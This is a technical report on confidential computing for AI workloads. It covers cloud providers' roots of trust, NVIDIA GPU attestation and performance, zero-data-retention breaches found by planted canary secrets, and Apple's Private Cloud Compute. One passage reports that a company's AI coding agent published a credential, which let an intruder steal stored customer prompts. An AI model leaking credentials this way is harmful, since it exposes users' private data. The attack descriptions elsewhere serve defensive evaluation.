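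Liguori wrote for AWS that NCC had "affirmed our claims" (*AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*). That is accurate for the design as AWS described it in early 2023, but NCC's affirmation is much weaker evidence about the firmware running on a particular server today.

### GPU and Trainium servers

AWS has promoted Nitro as protection for AI workloads since at least 2024, arguing that a system without administrator access suits generative AI data (AWSInsider, 2024). According to Wilson's slides, AWS enforces confidentiality "across hardware platforms and AI accelerators by design".

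The design paper gives less detail, mentioning accelerators where it describes how the Nitro Hypervisor assigns them to virtual machines and recovers from their hardware errors. A GPU server therefore gets the same main-board checks, encrypted storage and network, and staff restrictions as any other EC2 server. No AWS employee has a command for reading the insurer's letters, whether they are in ordinary memory or in a GPU.

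The security chip protects storage on the main board, but a GPU has its own firmware storage and receives commands directly from the tenant's driver. The controller manages firmware on other components, which may include GPUs, but the paper does not explain how it would check a chip that NVIDIA designed. NVIDIA's GPUs have their own root of trust for this purpose.

Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015, designs both the Trainium accelerator and the Nitro hardware. AWS can therefore change the accelerator, its firmware and the card that supervises the server together, without depending on another chip designer. Customers get one company accountable for all three, but lose the separate check that a second company's hardware might provide.

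### Google's Titan and OpenTitan

Google announced its server security chip, Titan, in 2017. The chip sits between the stored start-up firmware and the component that reads it, and checks the firmware's signature before the server can start. Google's counterpart to the Nitro Cards is Titanium, a set of dedicated hardware and software that takes over network and storage work from the main processor.

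Google controls Titan's design and the keys that approve the firmware. Customers can check the start-up record of their own virtual machine through Google's Shielded VM feature, but that record doesn't cover Google's firmware beneath it. Checking a host's firmware also doesn't show what firmware an attached TPU has loaded. Google designs the TPU and could build in a check of its firmware, as Amazon could with Trainium.

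OpenTitan is a related chip whose design anyone can read. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing it were on sale, seven years after the project began. Nuvoton makes the chip, and Google planned to bring it to its data centres later that year. lowRISC, the non-profit that hosts the project, is developing a second version in public and expects that work to continue into the first half of 2027.

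Titan and OpenTitan are separate chips on the circuit board, so someone with physical access could insert a device into the connection between the security chip and the firmware storage. The chip would then check clean firmware while the server loads different firmware. Putting the root of trust inside the processor or accelerator makes this attack much harder, and Google, Microsoft, AMD and NVIDIA founded a project to do so.

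### Microsoft and Caliptra

The project, Caliptra, is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs, network cards and drives. Its founders wanted consistency as well as openness. Slides from Hot Chips (2023), a conference on chip design, describe servers in which some components have different kinds of root of trust and others have none. The operator then needs a different checking procedure for each.

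Caliptra's size should not deter chip makers, because it is small. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counted 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete version, about 62% of them for cryptography. A modern GPU has at least tens of billions of transistors.

It is much less clear which chips contain Caliptra. Early in the project, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that Microsoft and Google seemed certain to require it in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips they bought. Microsoft's *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) described "broad adoption". Yet ABI Research found that no vendor had announced a specific product line with Caliptra, although it expected progress in 2026. One publicly named product, a server-control chip from Axiado, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option, but it isn't an accelerator.

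Part of the delay is ordinary chip development. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the group that maintains the code, released Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025 as a circuit description, which a chip maker still had to build into a new chip and manufacture. A customer who wants a Caliptra-protected accelerator should therefore ask whether the exact model and version includes Caliptra, since the maker's membership of the project doesn't show that it does.

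Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes Azure Boost, a server controller that runs Microsoft's management software separately from the customer's processors, much as the Nitro Cards do. Azure Boost admits only servers with an approved security configuration to Azure. A separate control module contains Microsoft's own BMC, whose built-in root of trust authenticates and measures the BMC's firmware.

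Microsoft has also built its own hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. Cloud companies usually keep HSMs in a central cluster, and servers send requests to it over the network. Microsoft installs its HSM, called Azure Integrated HSM, in every new Azure server. If the insurer keeps its signing key in this HSM, its software can send the HSM a document and receive a signature without having access to the key.

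This prevents an attacker from copying the key out of memory and using it elsewhere, but not from misusing it on the same server. A malicious library inside the insurer's program could use the HSM to sign or decrypt data whenever the program could. The HSM also doesn't protect model weights while a GPU is using them, because the GPU needs the weights themselves.

In April 2026, Microsoft published the firmware of its hardware security module (HSM) and an independent audit. It said customers would be able to use the module in its newest generation of virtual machines within weeks. Microsoft designed the HSM to meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Level 3 requires strong resistance to tampering.

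### A measured boot with layered keys

Caliptra's start-up shows how a chip can do more than record altered firmware: it can also withhold keys from it. The method depends on a key derivation function (KDF), which turns a secret and some other data into a new secret. At each stage, the chip computes:

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of next stage)

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the project's specification, describes these main steps:

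1. At power-on, the hardware reads an encrypted seed from the chip's fuses and decrypts it. Every chip has a different seed. The hardware uses it to derive a first secret and immediately erases the decrypted copy.
2. Code in read-only memory uses the first secret to create the chip's factory identity, a key pair that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The code mixes in a random value that the chip's owner can burn into further fuses. This gives the chip a second identity that the manufacturer did not create.
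4. The code checks the signatures on Caliptra's firmware and hashes the first stage. It derives that stage's secret from the hash and from the chip's security settings, including whether anyone has enabled debugging.
5. The first stage hashes Caliptra's main firmware, derives a secret for it, and starts it without passing on its own secret.
6. As the rest of the larger chip starts, each stage deposits the hash of the next one in Caliptra. Caliptra can then sign a statement listing them all.

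To illustrate what happens when firmware is altered, suppose the current secret is 37 and a toy KDF multiplies it by the next stage's hash, then takes the remainder after dividing by 101. Real secrets and hashes are hundreds of bits long.

| | Genuine firmware | Altered firmware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the firmware | 25 | 26 |
| Its secret | 37 × 25 = 925, remainder 16 | 37 × 26 = 962, remainder 53 |
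| Hash of the following stage | 40 | 40 |
| The following stage's secret | 16 × 40 = 640, remainder 34 | 53 × 40 = 2,120, remainder 100 |

The altered firmware gets the secret 53, so it can't decrypt anything that the genuine firmware encrypted with 16. The next stage's secret is wrong too, even though that stage is unchanged. The attacker may well know that the genuine hash is 25, since the maker can publish it. But computing 16 from 25 also requires 37, which the earlier stage never passed on.

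In the toy version, someone who knows 53 and 26 can reverse the multiplication, recover 37 and then calculate 16. A real KDF must be infeasible to reverse, so Caliptra uses HMAC, which is based on a cryptographic hash.

Each secret also produces a signing key, and the previous stage issues a certificate for that key containing the new stage's hash. Altered firmware can sign statements only with a key whose certificate contains the altered firmware's hash, so it would fail the attestation check that protects the insurer's letters.

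The method also helps after a break-in. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the genuine firmware and steals its secret, the maker can fix the flaw. The corrected firmware has a different hash, so it receives a new secret that the attacker has never had. However, firmware updated legitimately also can't decrypt anything encrypted under the old secret, unless the system re-encrypts it before the update. The owner can still recognise the chip, because its factory and owner identities do not depend on the firmware version.

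The owner's random value guards against theft of the chip's original secret at the factory. An employee who copied that secret could imitate the chip's factory identity but could not derive the identity that includes the owner's value. Caliptra has room for only two such values. The owner also has to register the new identity carefully, because a thief with the original secret could otherwise register a fake one.

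Caliptra can still sign false information if it receives false information. The specification lists as threats an attacker who changes a measurement on its way to Caliptra and a surrounding chip that sends a manipulated one. It also excludes attackers who open the chip's package.

### Who signs, who checks and what is covered

AWS signs Nitro's firmware, so nobody else can install a version that the controller will accept. Caliptra requires two signatures on its own firmware, one from the chip maker and one from the owner, which in a cloud is normally the provider. Tenants don't sign the firmware in either system. If the owner's key is also fixed in the chip's fuses, an attacker who steals only the chip maker's signing key can't install malicious Caliptra firmware on Microsoft's servers.

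| | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can inspect the design | AWS and reviewers it admits | Google for Titan, anyone for OpenTitan and Caliptra | Anyone for Caliptra and the HSM's firmware, Microsoft for Azure Boost |
| Who approves the firmware | AWS | Google for servers with Titan | Chip maker and owner for Caliptra |
| What a customer can check | The software in its own instance | The start-up of its own virtual machine | The HSM's hardware, firmware and configuration |
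| What the design covers | The host in detail, accelerators by a general claim | The host, with no automatic coverage of TPU firmware | The host, and any accelerator that contains Caliptra |

On AWS, the insurer can use instance attestation, which AWS introduced in 2025, to confirm that its server started from the exact software image it prepared. But AWS's own system produces the evidence, so the insurer can't use that evidence to detect a version of the system that falsifies it.

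Customers may eventually get more control over hardware identities. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an October conference included a session by Google and AMD engineers on letting data-centre operators and their tenants add their own identity certificates to hardware. A tenant could then recognise a machine without relying only on the manufacturer's certificate.

### Must customers take the design on trust?

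A sceptical customer might object that, with these systems, it must still trust the company it wanted to check. The customer can't read Nitro's firmware, and even if it could, it couldn't independently confirm that its server runs that version. The providers respond mainly with audits, open designs and formal verification.

NCC Group found no gaps in the design of Amazon's Nitro, but its review excluded the firmware, where programming mistakes would be. Its 2023 audit of Caliptra did examine the firmware, including the code in read-only memory. A clean design review followed by a clean code review would be much better evidence of security than the Nitro report alone.

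Caliptra's audit took place under OCP SAFE, a programme that Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project created in 2023. Microsoft explains that an approved reviewer examines a component and signs a statement about it, and that anyone can read a short version of the results.

Open designs let outsiders look for mistakes. They can't show that a factory built the chip from the published design, or that the chip maker connected it correctly to everything else. Attestation helps because a certified chip can identify its firmware, but the customer still has to trust the manufacturer that certified the chip. Microsoft argues that its HSM makes trust "verifiable rather than contractual". That is fair for the published firmware, but the HSM is only a small part of an Azure server.

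Formal verification gives the strongest evidence about the code it covers. Engineers describe mathematically what a program should do, then prove that it does so for every possible input. A proof covers every sequence of starting and stopping virtual machines, while a test of a million sequences might miss the one that exposes another customer's memory.

AWS applied this method to the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the hypervisor that controls the tables determining which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines, all checked by computer, and Wilson's later slides give 330,000. In June 2026, Saidi reported in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the models and proofs establish, among other properties, that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.

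The proof currently covers the operations that create, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into a program, work correctly. An attacker who flips bits by disturbing the memory chips breaks the assumption about hardware. AWS offers the engine only on servers with its Graviton5 processor, so the insurer's GPU server, which has Intel processors, doesn't have it.

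Outsiders can judge the proof better once they can read it. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS would give customers access to the code and proofs. In June, Saidi still described third-party access as a plan. Even with access, a customer would need evidence that its server runs the proved version of the code.

The strength of the objection depends on whom the customer fears. The insurer mainly needs protection from other tenants, criminals and a dishonest technician. Nitro's separate hardware, signed firmware and limits on staff address those threats well, even though much of the design is private. An AI lab that fears the provider, or a government that could compel it, has stronger grounds to object. An audit from 2023 or a proof of one component can't settle that doubt, because the provider signs its own firmware and produces the evidence about it.

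Responsibility for a firmware fault depends on who holds these powers. If a tenant found a way to alter a motherboard's firmware on AWS, only AWS could have prevented it, and the controller's checks should detect the change at the next start-up. AWS could then restore a clean copy. The insurer could do little except encrypt its data and check its own software image. If the flaw were in a chip's read-only code, the chip maker would have to correct it in new chips, and the provider would have to decide whether to keep renting out the old ones.

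## Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

The security hardware of Amazon, Google and Microsoft keeps tenants and most staff away from a server's firmware, but the provider still helps decide what firmware the server runs. A tenant who doesn't trust the provider needs protection that the provider can't secretly turn off. NVIDIA has built such protection into its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. With it, the tenant relies less on the provider and more on the chip makers.

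Confidential computing on a GPU also requires the tenant's software to run in a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's hardware extends the protected area from the virtual machine to the GPU.

NVIDIA has not published a complete specification of its GPU confidential computing system. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University worked out much of the H100's design from patents, talks, forum posts and their own experiments. They could modify only the open-source kernel driver, not the rest of NVIDIA's system.

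### How data reach the GPU

Suppose the insurer wants to train on its claim letters without letting the provider read them. The protection has five parts:

1. **A key in the chip.** NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never reveals this key to software, firmware or the host server. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so others can confirm that the GPU is genuine.
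2. **A firmware check.** A small security processor starts first, from code that nobody can change. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of a second processor, which manages the GPU. That processor then starts a third, which handles security tasks such as wiping memory. Gu and colleagues could not observe how the GPU checks the third processor's firmware, but they expect that it also verifies a signature.
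3. **An encrypted session.** The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, using an industry standard called SPDM. They derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different directions and purposes.
4. **A staging buffer.** The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the provider can also read. The driver encrypts a batch of letters and puts the result in the buffer. The GPU copies it and decrypts it in its own protected memory. Both sides keep a count of messages, so the GPU rejects an old batch if the provider sends it again.
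5. **A block on the host.** An administrator can normally read a GPU's memory and change its settings over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks access to its protected memory, which can be about 90% of the total, and to most of its control registers.

Gu and colleagues tested the block on registers by reading the whole 16 MB register area of two H100s, four bytes at a time. On the GPU in confidential mode, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero.

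When the insurer leaves, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before other software can reach it. This protects the letters if the provider assigns the GPU to another customer.

### What is encrypted and what is only blocked

The H100 does not encrypt the letters and weights in its own memory, so only access controls protect them there. NVIDIA's design relies on nobody opening the chip package and probing the memory inside.

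| Where the data are | Protection |
| --- | --- |
| The virtual machine's memory | Encrypted by the processor |
| Letters, weights and results in the staging buffer | Encrypted |
| Commands to wipe GPU memory | Signed but not encrypted, so the host can read them but can't change them unnoticed |
| Some message headers and completion signals | Neither encrypted nor signed |
| The H100's own memory | Access controls only |
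| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted on Hopper, encrypted on newer eight-GPU Blackwell systems |

Some descriptions of the technology blur this distinction. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data as encrypted in GPU memory, but it tested speed and took the security as given. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) mention encrypted GPU memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, a server card whose memory is outside the chip package, and not for the B200, the Blackwell GPU tested in the paper.

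An attacker who copies the staging buffer still needs a key to read the letters, but one who gets past the H100's access controls can read them immediately. Physical attacks on other parts of the server can also defeat confidential computing.

### How the insurer checks the GPU

In confidential mode, attestation must cover both the virtual machine and the GPU. The security company CENSUS built a procedure for this on Google Cloud, using an H100 and an Intel processor. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how the two checks fit together, and Gu and colleagues explain the GPU's part in more detail.

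1. The insurer's computer sends a random challenge number to the virtual machine. The virtual machine creates a certificate for its connection. Intel's attestation system signs a statement containing the challenge number, the certificate's hash and measurements of the virtual machine's software.
2. The insurer checks the signature, the number and the measurements. It then connects only to the machine that holds that certificate, so an attacker can't send it to a different machine after the check.
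3. A program in the virtual machine creates a new challenge number for the GPU. A verifier also collects five certificates that connect the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
4. The verifier asks NVIDIA's online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. If it has, the check fails.
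5. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, including hashes of its firmware and settings. The verifier checks the signature and compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA has signed. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.
6. If everything matches, the insurer's key server can release the keys that decrypt the letters and the model.

The driver doesn't accept work until a user in the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready, which should happen only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. In its release notes, however, NVIDIA recommends regular attestation.

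The reference values depend on the firmware and driver versions that the GPU reports, so old firmware with a known flaw could match those for its own version. The insurer should check for a match and also set a minimum version.

The GPU's report also doesn't show that the driver is trustworthy. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session even if the GPU's firmware is genuine. The insurer therefore has to verify the driver when it checks the virtual machine. If it checked only the GPU, it could send its letters through a driver that copies them.

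Larger systems need proof that all the parts belong together. Otherwise, an attacker could answer a challenge with a valid report from a genuine GPU in another machine. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, listed such relay and substitution attacks among the problems that the industry still had to solve.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

Confidential mode on Hopper at first gave each virtual machine only one GPU, which is too small for many large models. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs. To improve performance, it does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, so someone who could tap those links might read parts of the model or the insurer's data.

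Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with high-level access could record encrypted traffic and try to break it. To get new keys, the customer has to shut down the virtual machine and start it again, which would interrupt a week-long training run.

According to an answer to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, Blackwell GPUs have special hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed. In August 2025, before this feature was available, NVIDIA limited each confidential virtual machine to one B200, but called the limit temporary. A forum user later confirmed that eight B200s worked together with full NVLink encryption.

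NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container system now list the B200 and the newer B300 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use. A virtual machine that uses several GPUs must receive all the GPUs in the server, and the operator can't put only some of them in confidential mode. That suits the insurer, which is renting all eight GPUs in a B300 server.

Confidential mode is less convenient for an AI lab that trains on thousands of GPUs, because a Blackwell GPU in this mode can't exchange data directly with a network card. Data for another server must first go through the CPU and the slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown.

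Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to let GPUs read a virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, which would make the staging buffer unnecessary. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support for this was not yet shipping on their B200 system.

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is meant to provide direct access and protect a much larger system. NVIDIA announced the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack at the CES trade show in 2026, VentureBeat reported. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. NVIDIA says the design encrypts traffic among the GPUs, between GPUs and processors, and to other devices. NVIDIA's previous processor, Grace, did not support confidential computing.

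| Generation | Most GPUs in one protected area | Traffic between GPUs | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 8 | Not encrypted | Shipping and supported |
| Blackwell | 8 | Encrypted | Shipping and supported |
| Vera Rubin | 72 | Encrypted | Racks shipping, but not in the container system's support list |

Vera Rubin systems have begun shipping to customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026) reported in September that the server maker Supermicro had begun shipping complete racks.

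Even after a rack is delivered, its customer may not be able to use all 72 GPUs in confidential mode. A buyer should ask for a working demonstration of rack-wide attestation, including evidence that the provider can't substitute one component for another.

### How much speed the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the performance lost to confidential computing on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without confidential computing, using the same GPUs and disks. They restarted the system between runs because an earlier test without proper controls had shown a 16% loss for a workload whose actual loss was 2%.

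They found that well-configured systems for serving models usually lost 1–3% of their speed. Other workloads and software settings produced much larger losses. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving a model with modified software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% in the worst test |
| Serving a model with standard software | 1 | 34–39% less output |
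| Serving a 229-billion-weight model, with 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| The same model and answer length | 8 | About 3% less output |
| The same model, with 256-token answers | 8 | 14% less output |
| Training with 16-bit numbers, or training a tuned mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time per step |

The standard serving software lost so much speed because confidential mode made the GPU wait for each new token to be copied out before it started on the next one. Normally, the GPU works on the next token during the copy. Asad and Grunseid recovered most of the lost speed by moving the copying to a separate thread.

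NVIDIA claims that confidential computing delivers up to 98% of unprotected speed. It tested a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 system, using modified serving software and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. The loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%. "Up to 98%" is a poor estimate for planning because only two of the 14 test settings reached 98% of normal output, and the average was about 96%. The results broadly agree with those of Asad and Grunseid for serving, but NVIDIA's test did not cover training.

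#### Why transfers cost more than calculations

Suppose two jobs each need ten seconds of calculation on one GPU, and neither can calculate while it waits for data. One sends 1 GB to the GPU and the other sends 100 GB. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of about 50 GB per second without protection, and about 10 GB per second for large transfers in confidential mode.

| Data sent | Normal time | Confidential time | Increase |
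| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GB | 0.02 + 10 = 10.02 seconds | 0.1 + 10 = 10.1 seconds | 0.8% |
| 100 GB | 2 + 10 = 12 seconds | 10 + 10 = 20 seconds | 67% |

The calculations take the same time in both modes because the GPU works on decrypted data. The transfers take five times as long, partly because only about one processor core at a time can encrypt data for each GPU. The difference could be even larger, since Asad and Grunseid give a confidential transfer speed of only 3.5 GB per second elsewhere in the paper. At that speed, the 100 GB job would take about 39 seconds.

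If the insurer's 200,000 letters average 5 KB each, they total only 1 GB, and sending them to the GPUs would add almost no delay. A service that keeps moving weights or cached conversations between ordinary memory and the GPU would slow down much more, so Asad and Grunseid recommend keeping both on the GPU.

Confidential mode slows even small commands. Each request to start work on the GPU took about 3.5 microseconds without it and 15.7 with it. In a test with 181 requests per step, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded all the requests in advance and submitted them together, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.6 with it.

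Asad and Grunseid suggest estimating the loss by multiplying the number of requests by 12 microseconds. They call that figure a floor, so the result is a minimum. For 181 requests it is 2.2 milliseconds, while the loss in their test was 3.7 milliseconds.

The problem is different in training, where the GPUs must exchange results throughout each step. NVLink encryption slowed these exchanges by about 10% in one set of tests and made small messages take about four times as long. If the insurer's week of training took 13% longer, that would add about 22 hours. The extra time is probably worthwhile to protect medical letters, but the insurer should include it in the rental period.

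### What outside researchers found

Gu and colleagues found that the provider could still learn something about a tenant's work from information around the encrypted data. They did not recover the tenant's letters, weights or keys from the H100.

Commands to the GPU had encrypted contents but unencrypted headers, so a provider could read how many parts some commands had and infer the type of command with high accuracy. The researchers also timed 4,394 transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones. Someone watching the traffic might use these differences to learn about the insurer's activity, but could not use them to read a letter.

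The processor that wipes GPU memory can check and decrypt incoming data but can't encrypt its replies, so the signals it returns to the driver are unprotected. Gu and colleagues warn that the host could alter these signals, but they did not demonstrate an attack that exposed data this way.

The block on control registers also left 1,042 four-byte fields readable. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't easily judge whether these fields are harmless. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain the fields. They also recommended encrypting the command headers and hiding the timing differences.

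Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team. Neither their paper nor their 2026 conference presentation includes a reply from NVIDIA. In the presentation, they called the technology a major step forward but still listed exposed command information and timing differences as weaknesses.

CENSUS made broader criticisms after testing an early version of Google's service in April 2025. One was that outsiders can't verify Google's virtual-machine firmware. CENSUS could compare a measurement of it with Google's expected value, but could not inspect the source code. The complaint did not concern GPU firmware, but much of NVIDIA's is also still closed to outside review, so attestation can show that the code is NVIDIA's but not that it is safe.

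CENSUS also criticised the concentration of trust in vendors. It gave the example of Intel, which could derive a private key used in processor attestation and sign a false statement that customers would accept, though CENSUS considered such abuse unlikely.

NVIDIA has similarly concentrated power over GPU attestation. It certifies the chips, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and reports which certificates it has revoked. The insurer can run NVIDIA's verifier on its own computer to rely less on NVIDIA's online verification service, but it still needs NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. Intel and Google received the first version of the CENSUS report for comment, but CENSUS does not mention sending it to NVIDIA, and the report includes no response from the company.

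The third criticism was that CENSUS could not turn on MIG, which divides a GPU among several tenants. The system returned "Not Supported", and CENSUS could not determine whether the cause was Google's service, the hardware or NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA's newer support list still includes only whole GPUs. This makes confidential computing more expensive for small models, but it also avoids leaks between tenants on the same GPU.

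CENSUS also found that the virtual machine crashed after installing driver version 565 instead of version 550, which NVIDIA's deployment guide specified. A customer might therefore have to choose between a version that works and one that includes a security fix, so it should test updates on a spare machine before it needs them.

### Who can fix a flaw

Only NVIDIA can correct a flaw in the GPU's firmware, and the provider has to install the fix. But the insurer can refuse to release its keys until the GPU reports the new version. This gives the insurer more control than it has over most of the provider's firmware.

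The insurer is responsible for checking its own virtual machine, including the driver and training program. NVIDIA and independent researchers have the best chance of finding a flaw in the approved firmware before an attacker does. The researchers would have a better chance if NVIDIA published more of the code.

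## Inference services that can prove what software they run

Once its model is trained, the insurer may prefer to send its staff's prompts to a company that runs models for others. The insurer then has no virtual machine of its own to check. Many of these companies promise zero data retention (ZDR), meaning that they will not store prompts and answers after processing a request. Their software could still store them, and a changed setting might cause it to do so without any customer noticing.

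A few services give customers evidence of what software they run. The customer's device sends a prompt only after the server has attested which program it is running, and outsiders can inspect that program to see whether it stores anything.

### How zero data retention failed in 2026

The security company Dragos tested the promise by planting secrets in prompts. It sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). The prompts contained unique web links and working keys to empty AWS accounts. Each secret went into only one prompt, so any use of it revealed which route had leaked. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings.

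A prompt may pass through several companies before it reaches a model, and each can read the whole prompt. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and that several hundred ran through a system nobody could identify. One router, a service that forwards requests to other companies' models, was passing traffic to a marketplace it had not disclosed. A customer's privacy setting bound only the first company on the route.

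None of the three breached providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. In the other two, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). This doesn't prove that those two providers stored prompts, because an intruder can copy a prompt while the server is processing it. If a provider keeps its ZDR promise, an intruder can't steal old prompts but can still copy those that arrive during the break-in.

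Evidence of retention is stronger elsewhere. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, admitted on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them. Some of those requests were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, and found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. It deleted the stored links and turned the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed. Dragos also found that resellers in one marketplace could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts.

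The inference provider Together AI kept samples of customers' prompts for software testing. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI coding agent published a credential to the private store holding them, and an intruder downloaded the samples. Nothing indicates that zero data retention (ZDR) covered these samples.

OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. Some of the endpoints lost eligibility only as a precaution, so not all 125 were proven violations. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter now requires validation before it restores an endpoint's eligibility,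 and is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously.

The test works only if someone uses the bait, so a provider that stored every prompt but never opened a link or tried a key would pass.

### One request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run models too large for its phones and laptops. It described the design in a long security post, *Private Cloud Compute*, and later in a security guide. Suppose one of the insurer's claims handlers asks an iPhone to summarise a letter, and the phone needs a larger model:

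1. The phone asks for servers that offer the model, without naming the user. Another company runs a relay that hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use token shows that the phone may use the service, and Apple signs these tokens in a way that prevents it from recognising them later.
2. Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests, offers a small set of servers. Each has an attestation signed with a key in its Secure Enclave, Apple's built-in security processor. The attestation contains an encryption key for the server and hashes of its software.
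3. The phone checks that Apple certified the hardware and that the hashes match an entry in a public log. It rejects any server that fails.
4. The phone encrypts the letter with a new key, then encrypts that key separately for each accepted server. The relay and the load balancer pass on data that they can't read.
5. One server decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns an encrypted summary and deletes both texts.

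#### How the phone checks the log

Apple's log is append-only, so Apple can add a software release but can't remove or change an old one without detection. Such logs arrange hashes in a tree. In a log with four releases, A to D, the operator hashes each release, hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D), and hashes the two pair results into a single root, which it signs.

To prove that release C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The phone already has the hash of C from the server's attestation, so it can calculate the root and compare it with the signed one. It needs two extra hashes for four releases, and only 20 for a million. If Apple later altered release A, the root would change, and anyone who had kept the old root could show that the log had been changed.

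The hashes alone don't show what the software does, so Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update became available. It also publishes source code for some security-critical parts and a research environment where outsiders can run the server software on a Mac.

#### What remains on the server, and who can look

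Apple designed the servers to keep no user data once they have sent the answer. The Secure Enclave also creates a new encryption key for the data drive at every restart and does not save the old one. If a bug left part of the letter on the drive, the next restart would make it unreadable.

The servers have no debugging tools or remote shell, the command line that administrators normally use to log in. Apple left these out because anyone who can use them to investigate a fault can also use them to read users' data. It also left out general-purpose logging. Only log entries and measurements of types that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server. Engineers therefore have less information during an outage, and they must release new software, which appears in the public log, to collect another kind of measurement.

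If Apple added a way to log in to its servers, phones would not send data to the new software version until Apple had recorded it in the log. Researchers could then find the login in the published image, although perhaps only after the version had been in use for weeks. AWS could make the same change to Nitro almost unnoticed.

#### Why an attacker can't choose the server

An attacker who controls a few servers might try to steer one person's requests to them. Requests reach the load balancer without the user's identity, so it can't single out the claims handler's. Suppose, for illustration, that Apple has 10,000 servers, the attacker controls ten, and the phone accepts five at random. There is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five is the attacker's, so the attacker could hope to read at most one in 200 of the handler's requests. To read most of them, the attacker would have to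 compromise a large share of the servers, and would be more likely to be noticed.

### Designs from Google and Anthropic, and newer services

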